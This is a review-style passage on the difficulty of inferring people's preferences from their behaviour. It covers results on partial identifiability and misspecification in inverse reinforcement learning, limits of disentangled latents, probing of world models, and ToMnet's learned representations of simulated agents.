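Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They identify three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy and have a short description once the policy is known.

One explanation of a person's behaviour combines a planner that ignores its reward function with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and pairs this with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and a planner that always takes the worst action. Under these explanations, a person who always takes red either wants nothing,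 wants to take red, or wants to do anything but take red and fails every time.

These pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that describes a compatible pair can produce the policy with one short extra step that runs the planner on the reward function. A few more short steps turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest program for a compatible pair were 10,000 characters long and the extra steps added 100, each degenerate pair would need at most 10,100 characters.

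Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a person from someone who wants the exact opposite. For any compatible pair of planner and reward, there is another in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before doing what the old one did. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is longer only by the two reversals. In the 73% example, d = 1 and β = 1 become d = −1 and β = −1, so she now prefers blue by one unit but tends to pick whichever block she values less. A robot that believed this would work against her whenever it tried to help.

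Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people find reasonable are *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable planner would have to record the size of every human bias. For instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The paper labels this part of the case a conjecture, and the result about opposite preferences doesn't depend on it.

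A critic could instead object to the measure of simplicity, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The true planner and reward function would be the simplest explanation in a language that represented them with the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations like reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take only short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so their conclusion is less exact than their first theorem. But designing a language that gave the true answer such a short program would require already knowing what the person wanted.

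Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the planner that ignores rewards among the simplest options. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work because one part of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

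People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call them *normative assumptions* and recommend looking for a minimal set.

They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that his cards are better. The action is the same, but she bases it on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might tell the two cases apart, if they knew what each part of it represented. This doesn't settle whether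 a robot's latent distinguishes such causes, because the latent is part of the robot's model, not of her reasoning.

### What a correct model of choice leaves open

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, roboticists usually assume a particular planner. Even then, the reward function may be only *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but don't single one out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains undecided for a planner that is always optimal, one that is noisily rational, and a variant in which the person also tries to keep her actions varied.

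If a person is noisily rational and the robot knows her precision, then all the reward functions that fit her policy rank policies in the same order. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot helps her in the same environment. A perfectly optimal person reveals less. If her only decision is among three blocks and she always takes red, the robot learns that red is best but not which of the other two she prefers.

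Reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. In the earlier example, the person drops half the blue blocks, so rewards of 10 for a blue block in the tower and 0 for a dropped one make reaching for blue worth 5 on average, less than the 6 she gets for red. Rewards of 6 for a blue block in the tower and 4 for a dropped one have the same average, so they predict the same behaviour. Once practice has cut her drops to one in five, the original rewards make reaching for blue worth 8, and she should switch to blue. The alternative rewards make it worth only 5.6, so she should stay with red.

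Stranger reward functions fit the original behaviour equally well. One gives 1,000 for a blue block in the tower and −990 for a dropped one, and another swaps those two values. While she drops half the blocks, reaching for blue is worth an average of 5 under both. If her drop rate falls from 50% to 49%, reaching for blue becomes worth about 25 under the first and about −15 under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the new environment differs at all in how actions lead to outcomes, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new one. The same is true if there is a change in the *discount factor*, which is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a person behaves the same whether she gets 10 for placing a block or 9 for picking it up one step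 earlier, provided that putting it back cancels the gain. At 0.5, the later reward is worth only 5 to her when she picks the block up, so the two reward functions can lead to different behaviour.

Common sense rules out a reward of 1,000 points for dropping a block, but only by assuming something about what people want, which behaviour alone cannot establish. These theorems cover every mathematically possible reward function, so they show how much inferring what people want from behaviour depends on such assumptions. They don't show that a robot with sensible assumptions will usually go wrong.

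How much the ambiguity matters also depends on what the robot plans to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit the data and choosing the action whose worst result across that set is least bad. Suppose a robot can't tell whether a person takes the red block because she prefers it or out of habit, when she would prefer blue. Handing her the block she prefers loses her nothing. Handing her red when she prefers blue loses her 4 units, and handing her blue when she prefers red loses her 6. Sliding both blocks within reach makes her wait, which is a loss of 1 unit either way. The robot should therefore slide both, and it can do so without learning which explanation is true.

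The worst-case loss of the best action, here 1 unit, measures how far the data fall short of what the task needs. If it is too high, the robot needs more data or its designers have to accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the reward functions. A designer with good evidence that habits of this kind are rare could reasonably minimise the average loss instead.

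### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

No real person follows these formulas exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred rewards become misleading. A robot that assumes the wrong precision can still get the ranking right. Suppose it assumes a precision of 1 for the erratic person, whose precision is really 0.1. It will underestimate how much more she values red and how much she minds reaching by the same factor of ten, so it will still rank her options correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the noisily rational model, a wrong precision is the only error guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking.

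A habit is not an error of this kind. A robot whose model has no habit term will mistake h = 1 for an equally strong preference for red. This does less damage if the robot only needs to find her best course of action. The noisily rational model then tolerates any error, provided that in every situation the best action for her is also the one she takes most often. This may no longer hold if her habit is strong. Skalse and Abate find no kind of error that a robot assuming perfect optimality is guaranteed to tolerate.

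The results are worst for errors about the environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, or about the person's discount factor, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5. How often she drops a block is part of how her actions lead to outcomes, so a robot that slightly misjudges her skill could badly misjudge what she wants.

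Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for small errors in the recorded behaviour, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. For such a person, a tiny error is enough to reverse the apparent ranking of outcomes. They acknowledge that people are unlikely to have reward functions like this in practice. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data and an environment with only one agent, so it doesn't directly cover a person and a robot who adapt to each other.

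### Learning how people plan from tasks with known rewards

One response is to learn from data how a person's goals lead to actions, instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot using a noisily rational model can't distinguish between a student who underestimated the work and one who wanted to finish late. If the robot had seen the same student misjudge other tasks where it knew what the student wanted, it would have reason to favour the explanation that the student underestimated the work.

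Shah and colleagues turned this into a two-step procedure. They first trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning in tasks where the researchers supplied the true rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by adding information that behaviour doesn't contain, and by assuming that people plan the same way across similar tasks.

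The experiments also included a version without known rewards. It first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. This version assumes that people are close to optimal, which rules out someone who reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people acted optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of all the simulated people also chose noisily. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward a robot would earn by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred. It earned 89.5% on average with known rewards and 86.4% with the near-optimal start. Training the same kind of network to assume noisy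 rationality gave 79.7%, and training it to assume perfect optimality gave 67%.

When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the result predicted moves after the walls had changed better than any of their other methods. It predicted between 62% and 73% of moves correctly, depending on the simulated person, compared with 55% to 63% for the version with known rewards. Yet a robot that acted on its inferred rewards would have earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The planner and rewards together predicted behaviour well, but the rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the simulated person wanted.

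The successful versions also had drawbacks. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning method raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%, a larger gain than most of those from learning biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the idea needed better planning networks to be practical. However, the exact method scored only 8.7% when it assumed the person was optimal but she was noisily rational.

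Paying the person at the table a fixed sum for each block of a given colour could make her rewards known. The robot could learn from those rounds how often she drops blocks and how much habit affects her, and apply this when she builds for herself. But she may be more careful when paid, or have a habit that appears only when she uses her own blocks. For this reason, Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner strong, and they did not test it with real people.

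### When small modelling errors stay small

If nobody can build a perfect model of human behaviour, it matters whether a better model reliably leads to better inferences about what people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a discouraging and an encouraging answer.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, a model can match a person's true behaviour arbitrarily closely and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who is biased towards exactly the actions in the robot's data and has almost no bias elsewhere. The bias hardly changes her overall behaviour, but it changes everything the robot happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence too contrived to be likely in practice.

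Under two further assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

The error is the distance between the true and inferred numbers that define the reward function. The divergence measures how much the model's action probabilities differ from the person's, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c describes how sharply her behaviour differs from one reward to another. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

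One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, called *strong log-concavity*, roughly excludes cases where, as some reward rises, an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again. Many natural choices meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a small grid where moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

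Experiments support the view that a more accurate model of human behaviour gives a more accurate estimate of what a person wants. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the "true" human behaviour. They then tried to infer the position of the pad using a series of models, from one that assumed nearly optimal play to one that matched the network. The error shrank as the models came closer to the human behaviour.

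Hong and colleagues also show that small errors about a person's discount factor, or about how she thinks her actions affect the world, lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that the same kinds of error can be disastrous. The results differ mainly because the robot starts with different amounts of information about the reward. In Lunar Lander, the robot was given the player's goal of landing on a pad and had to infer only one number, the pad's position, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function.

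Suppose the robot knows that a dropped block is worth nothing and has worked out that reaching for blue is worth 5 to the person. If it thinks she succeeds 55% of the time when the true figure is 50%, it will infer that a blue block in the tower is worth 5 / 0.55, or about 9.1, instead of 10. The error is small because the robot knows the value of a dropped block. If that value could be anything, the data would also fit reward functions that give 1,000 points for success and others that give 1,000 points for failure.

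Skalse and Abate argue that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function fails in most real cases. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies very differently. These are good reasons not to treat the encouraging result as a general guarantee. It is more convincing when a robot already knows most of what a person cares about and needs to infer only a few remaining numbers.

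### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that human error can make preferences easier to infer. A perfectly reliable person at the table takes red every time, whether she values it one unit more than blue or ten, so the robot cannot tell the two cases apart. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot knows that her precision is 0.1, it can infer how much more she values red from how often she takes it, which is 52% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

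Chan and colleagues give an example with a car changing lanes. A driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver's behaviour does reveal it, because she starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

The study simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error, in 20 small random environments. The robot had to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a simulated person had. After 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds, at their most informative strength, made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

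The benefit depends on the robot knowing what kind of irrationality the person has. When the robot treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. But a robot that assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, could do better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because an experimenter can't look up a real person's reward function. The experimenter could ask participants what they want, but the same biases might affect their answers, and interpreting them would require another model of how people respond.

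## Why accurate prediction does not fix what a latent contains

Suppose a programmer builds simulated partners and sets two numbers for each. A partner's *goal*, g, is how much more she wants the blue block than the red one. Her *skill*, s, is how well she manages the long reach to the blue block, with 0 as average.

A model can predict a partner's behavior accurately whether its latent separates the partner's goal and skill, mixes them, or loses them. If the latent separates them, it has one number for each. If it mixes them, each number depends on both, but a calculation can still recover them. If it loses them, partners with different goals get the same latent, so no calculation on it can tell those partners apart.

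### Rotating the latent

Take a latent that stores g and s separately, and treat the pair as a point on graph paper. Rotating the paper by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (g − s) / √2 and v = (g + s) / √2.

A partner with a goal of 2 and a skill of 0 now has u = 1.41 and v = 1.41. One with a goal of 0 and a skill of 2 has u = −1.41 and v = 1.41. If the decoder starts by undoing the rotation, with g = (u + v) / √2 and s = (v − u) / √2, it recovers the original numbers and makes the same predictions as before. Training that scores only the predictions therefore gives both versions the same score. RILI's penalty, which keeps latents close to a standard normal distribution, wouldn't help either, because if g and s are independent and standard normal, so are u and v.

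The rotation matters to anyone who inspects the numbers one at a time. If a partner's goal rises from 2 to 3 while her skill stays the same, u and v both rise by 0.71. Across many partners whose goals and skills vary independently and by the same amount, v has a correlation of 0.71 with both goal and skill. A researcher who checked only the correlation with goal might label v "intent". A probe that reads u and v together recovers the goal perfectly.

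Some mixes are harder to undo. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an example with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They passed the true positions and speeds through a reversible nonlinear function. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, recovered them poorly, but a nonlinear probe recovered them perfectly, so the information may still be there when a simple probe fails.

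### Keeping only the sum

Suppose that the log-odds of a partner taking blue are g + s, where g is how much she wants blue and s is how much her skill favours it, and that her behaviour depends only on this sum. One partner wants blue and has average skill (g = 2, s = 0). Another doesn't care about colour but handles the long reach so well that she usually takes blue anyway (g = 0, s = 2). Both take blue 88% of the time, so a latent that stores only the number 2 predicts each of them as well as any latent could. A probe on that latent can't tell their goals apart, because it receives the same input for both partners.

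Such a probe can still score fairly well. If goals and skills vary independently and equally, its best estimate of a partner's goal is half the sum, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the true goal. In the rotated latent, v has the same correlation with the goal, even though the goal is fully recoverable from that latent. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by testing the probe on partners who behave alike but have different goals. A probe that reads both numbers in the rotated latent gives 2 for one partner and 0 for the other, while a probe that reads the sum gives 1 for both.

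A latent with eight or ten numbers can hold more than a sum, and training doesn't force it to discard the rest. But the encoder can only pass on what is in its record of a partner. If the record shows only how often she took blue, the encoder can't distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2). If the record also shows how often she dropped the block, the encoder could distinguish them, but the difference wouldn't help a decoder that only has to predict her next choice.

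A latent can lose all its information when a system trains it to forecast its own next value. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a latent that has collapsed to the same value for everybody can be forecast perfectly. RILI has some protection against this because its decoder has to turn the forecasts into rewards that match the real ones.

### Why more data does not separate the causes

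Machine-learning researchers call a representation *disentangled* if changing one underlying cause changes only one of its numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unsupervised training, which uses data without labels for the causes, cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

Their theorem concerns two or more independent causes, z. There are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, although every number in f(z) depends on every number in z. The 45-degree rotation is one of these functions when the causes are normally distributed, and the theorem covers other distributions too. Data generated from z could equally have come from f(z). A method that separates the causes if the data came from z must mix them if the data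 came from f(z), and we can't tell from the data which is true. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

The theorem assumes nothing about the data, but real data may have a structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate causes such as an object's shape and position. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the causes. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training. They found no reliable way to identify the models that separated causes well without using labels, and no consistent sign that those models needed fewer examples to learn later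 tasks. A robot may therefore be able to use a mixed latent well.

LILI and RILI learn from sequences of interaction, so a theorem about unordered data doesn't settle what they learn. But research on predictive networks leaves a similar ambiguity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. If two of these models make identical predictions, and those predictions are varied enough, their internal representations differ only by a linear transformation. This rules out curved mixes but allows the rotation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) covers more kinds of network, including autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, much as RILI does with a round's rewards. Its guarantee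 is approximate and also allows rotations.

When two models' predictions are only nearly identical, their representations may not even be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models and reduced the difference between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001 on a standard measure. The similarity between their representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. This can happen when a model is almost certain of one outcome, because it can then represent the unlikely outcomes very differently with almost no change in its predictions. A partner who nearly always takes red could be such a case, since predicting her puts little constraint on how the latent represents her attitude to the other blocks. In small experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may do better than the worst case.

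### What labels, settings and assumptions add

The most direct remedy is to measure a cause and train part of the latent to match it. For example, *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) uses scores from drills to train its representation of skill. The labels have to describe the cause itself, not only its effects. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a network trained to predict category labels can at best recover linear mixtures of the variables behind them, unless further conditions hold. Recording "took blue" or "took red" in every round supplies this weaker kind of label.

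Observing the same partner in several settings can also help separate goal from skill. Suppose a partner with a goal of 1 practises the long reach all week, and her skill rises from 0 to 2. In the rotated latent, u falls from 0.71 to −0.71 and v rises from 0.71 to 2.12, so their sum stays at 1.41. The researcher can conclude that u + v encodes the goal and that practice moves the latent in the direction of skill. But this depends on knowing that practice changed her skill and not her taste. If she also grew fond of blue, the researcher would mislabel both directions.

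*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys other sources of information that researchers have used, including the order of events, interventions, and paired observations from before and after a change. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), most of the mathematical guarantees assume a separate intervention on every hidden cause. For the partner in the tower task, that would mean changing her goal, skill, habits, fatigue and attention one at a time.

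Designers can instead build in an assumption about structure. They might limit how much information the latent can hold, as in an experiment with ToMnet, a network that predicts the behavior of simulated agents. Or they might require one number in the latent to stay constant all day and let another change between rounds, hoping that the first will represent the person's skill and the second their goal. But fatigue also changes during the day, so it would end up in the number meant for the goal.

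### Testing what a network learns from small datasets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data fit many. They reason that if a network has organised what it learned around some underlying state, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, it should favour patterns that depend on that state.

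Their test, called an inductive bias probe, retrains the network, which an ordinary probe does not do. The researchers choose a state to look for and generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state. They train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and compare the copies' answers on new examples. Each copy should give the same answer to examples that share a state, and often different answers to examples that don't. No single answer is correct, because many rules fit a small dataset.

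In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Newton's laws determine a planet's path from its state, which here meant its mass, relative position and relative velocity. The researchers then retrained the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

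They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them left out distance. A simple method that received the true states produced the correct law every time, so it was possible to pass the test.

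Vafa and colleagues found something close to the sum example in Othello, a board game in which different positions can allow the same legal moves. Their networks, trained on records of games, nearly always chose a legal next move. But when one was retrained to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with the wrong pieces that still allowed the correct legal moves. All five kinds of network tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. The training had still taught them something about the whole board. One network learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design without the earlier training.

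### Was the force lost or only hidden?

Retraining can change the representation it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the planetary experiment but kept the trained network fixed and used a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After retraining in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe reached only 0.45 from the planets' raw positions, so the network had already computed much of what the probe read. Internò and colleagues attribute the drop after retraining to narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

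Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the original networks predicted poorly, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy in them. Full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict internal energy during the retraining itself.

These results suggest that the force was mixed into the network but recoverable. Even so, the network failed to use it when learning a new task from little data. The linear probe is the more relevant test for designers who want to read a partner's preference from a fixed latent, while the retraining test is more relevant for those who want the robot to learn a new task from a few examples.

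In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show how much a network's design affects what it represents. They trained networks on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each could see. A linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 when the network saw two positions, but only about 0.9 when it saw 100. The network with the longer memory represented the shape of the whole ellipse instead, but it predicted the planet's path more accurately. A robot with a long memory might similarly predict its partner's behavior by continuing her past pattern, without precisely representing what produced it.

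### How far the lesson carries to people

Planets are in some ways an easy case because a planet's path and the masses determine the force on it, and physicists know the law behind it. A person's behaviour doesn't determine her preference in the same way, so finding a force inside an orbit model gives little reason to expect a preference inside a partner latent. LILI's latent also has less room for information that doesn't improve its forecasts, since it is only eight numbers long, while the orbit network used 768 for each position.

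The inductive bias probe would be difficult to apply to people. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the state before testing for it. For a person, researchers would have to decide which preferences, skills and habits she might have, then find examples in which the right answer depends only on her preference.

A defender of predictive models can reply that these examples test prediction too narrowly. In the sum example, the latent had to predict only one kind of round. Suppose the robot sometimes hands the partner whichever block she points to, so that her skill no longer matters and the log-odds of blue are just g. In these rounds, the partner with the pair (2, 0) still takes blue 88% of the time, but the one with (0, 2) now takes it 50% of the time. A latent that predicts both kinds of round accurately has to encode both g + s and g, and subtracting g from g + s gives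 s. The wider the range of situations a single latent can predict, the less information about the partner it can have lost.

This is a good reply, and a theorem supports a version of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each made up of a sequence of smaller ones. They prove that such an agent's policy must contain an accurate model of its surroundings. If an action has probability P of leading to some result, anyone who can query the policy can estimate P with an error of at most

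√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where n is the longest sequence the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. Suppose that a block handed to the partner ends up on the floor half the time, and that the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of up to 51 steps. Its policy then determines that probability to within about 0.11. With 501 steps, the error is at most 0.03.

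Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent need not contain any such model if it pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. A robot rewarded only for matching the next block is close to this case. Their theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, and a robot cannot see its partner's goals. However, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

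The theorem is also about the whole policy, so the information need not be in the latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that a system called TD-MPC2 could control a pendulum and a cart from camera images even though its latent was almost useless for forecasting 30 steps ahead. When they removed the parts trained on the task and planned with the latent alone, performance fell sharply, because those other parts had been compensating for the latent's errors.

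Even where the defender is right, the guarantee covers only how a partner *responds*. In the example with two kinds of round, g is whatever makes her choose blue when skill doesn't matter, which could be a liking for blue or a habit of pointing to it. A latent that predicted her in every possible situation would contain her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts with the whole policy and still can't tell what she wants without assumptions about her planner.

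## Reading latents learned from simulated partners

Researchers choose the goals and skills of simulated partners, so they can check a latent against those goals and skills. They can also create pairs of partners that are hard to find in real life, such as two with equal skill and opposite goals.

Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, modelled machines first, partly because the settings of real people are not known. They trained a network on simulated cars, and it predicted the movements of 12 unfamiliar cars almost perfectly. When they coloured a plot of the latents by the cars' known properties, the SUVs formed a tight cluster, but the sports cars were scattered. Although they knew each car's specifications, they concluded that the latents needed much more interpretation.

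### ToMnet's latents for goals and costs

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simulated agents would do. Each agent moved alone around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ended when it reached one of the objects. One part of ToMnet turns records of an agent's earlier episodes into a latent. In the later experiments, a second part summarises the current episode so far. A final part combines these with the map and predicts the agent's next move, the object it will end up with and the squares it will visit. Training scored only the predictions, and ToMnet never received an agent's reward function. Unlike LILI, ToMnet did not act, so the agents had no robot to respond to.

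In one experiment, nearly all of an agent's reward came from a single favourite object. Every agent lost 0.01 per move and planned its route perfectly. The researchers limited the latent to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents. Agents with the same favourite clustered together, and those for which ToMnet had no earlier behaviour as input were in the middle. This also happened when ToMnet predicted only the next move. A latent trained purely on behaviour can therefore represent a preference. But these agents differed only in their rewards, so there were no differences in skill or habit that could be confused with a preference.

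The researchers then raised the penalty per move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. Suppose an agent's favourite object is worth 1 and lies six moves away, while a worthless object lies two moves away. An ordinary agent scores 0.94 for fetching its favourite and −0.02 for fetching the other object. A high-penalty agent scores −2 for its favourite and −1 for the other object, so it takes the worthless one, as a tired person might take the red block near her hand.

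ToMnet predicted that an agent would head for the orange object from anywhere on a new map if its input showed that agent taking a long route to orange. When the input showed an agent taking a short path to a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would again take whatever was nearby.

The short path reveals little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the 20% of agents with a high cost always take the nearest object, and an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest one a quarter of the time. Ordinary agents that take the nearest object then also make up 20% of all agents. After one short path to green, the agent is equally likely to be either kind, and green has a 62.5% chance of being its favourite. A long path to orange would rule out a high cost and show that orange was the favourite. ToMnet's predictions were similarly cautious, but good predictions alone don't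 show that its latent represented cost and preference separately.

### Agents that differ in sight and memory

For a harder test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were themselves neural networks. They trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Some agents were blind and received only their own last move and reward. Others saw a five-by-five window around themselves but had no memory. A third type had both sight and memory. Each type included agents with each of the four favourites.

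With only two numbers in the latent, ToMnet learned poorly. With eight, the researchers found it hard to see any structure in the latent. They then added an *information bottleneck*. The encoder now gave a mean and a spread for each number instead of a single value, and training added the penalty

β × KL( q(z | past behaviour) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over the latent z, and p is the *prior*, a standard normal distribution used for an agent about which ToMnet has no information. KL measures how far q is from p, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A number in z that stays at the prior adds no penalty, so using a number lowers the loss only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

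With the bottleneck, four of the eight numbers stayed at the prior for every agent. Two others tracked the agent's type, and the remaining two tracked its favourite object. For blind agents, the two preference numbers also stayed at the prior. This was correct because a blind agent can't steer towards an object it can't see, so its favourite can't be inferred from its behaviour. The latent also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise. This difference resembles a habit more than a goal.

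The theorem by Locatello and colleagues implies that nothing guarantees such a clean separation of type and favourite. The blind agents may have helped to produce it, because their behaviour reveals their type but not their favourite. If every number mixed the two, as in the rotated latent of the previous section, the network could not leave any number at the prior for a blind agent. Keeping type and favourite separate lets it leave two numbers at the prior and avoid their share of the penalty. A population without blind agents might have produced a less readable latent.

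Even here, "favourite object" involves some interpretation. The researchers trained agents to seek one object, such as the blue one, and made agents with other favourites by swapping objects in what the agents saw. An agent that "preferred pink" was a network that sought blue and received pink objects as blue ones. ToMnet could not distinguish wanting pink from mistaking pink for blue, and its predictions didn't require it to. The difference would matter to someone who could correct the agent's vision, because the agent would then seek blue.

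### A test of what an agent has seen

Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. A child watches a character leave an object somewhere, then sees another character move it while the first isn't looking. The experimenter asks where the first character thinks the object is.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the false-belief test for the grid. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before returning to it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if it could see the swap, but behaved as if nothing had moved if it couldn't.

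ToMnet received the whole map as input and predicted both patterns. It was less exact about how far an agent could see and gave distant changes some chance of affecting the agent. It made much the same predictions even when trained without such changes.

This is the closest these experiments come to studying attention, since the agent acts on what it has noticed rather than on what is there. In another version, agents had different fields of view. Two numbers in the latent tracked how far an agent could see, and three tracked its favourite. The latents of agents with seven-square and nine-square views overlapped, probably because these agents rarely behaved differently.

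A latent can thus keep what an agent sees separate from what it wants, but this setting made the task easier than it would be with a person. For the version with different fields of view, the researchers also trained ToMnet on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were, and they acknowledge that people supply far less information of this kind. Each agent's field of view had a fixed size, whereas a person may look straight at the blue block and never consider using it.

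### Partners who differ in speed

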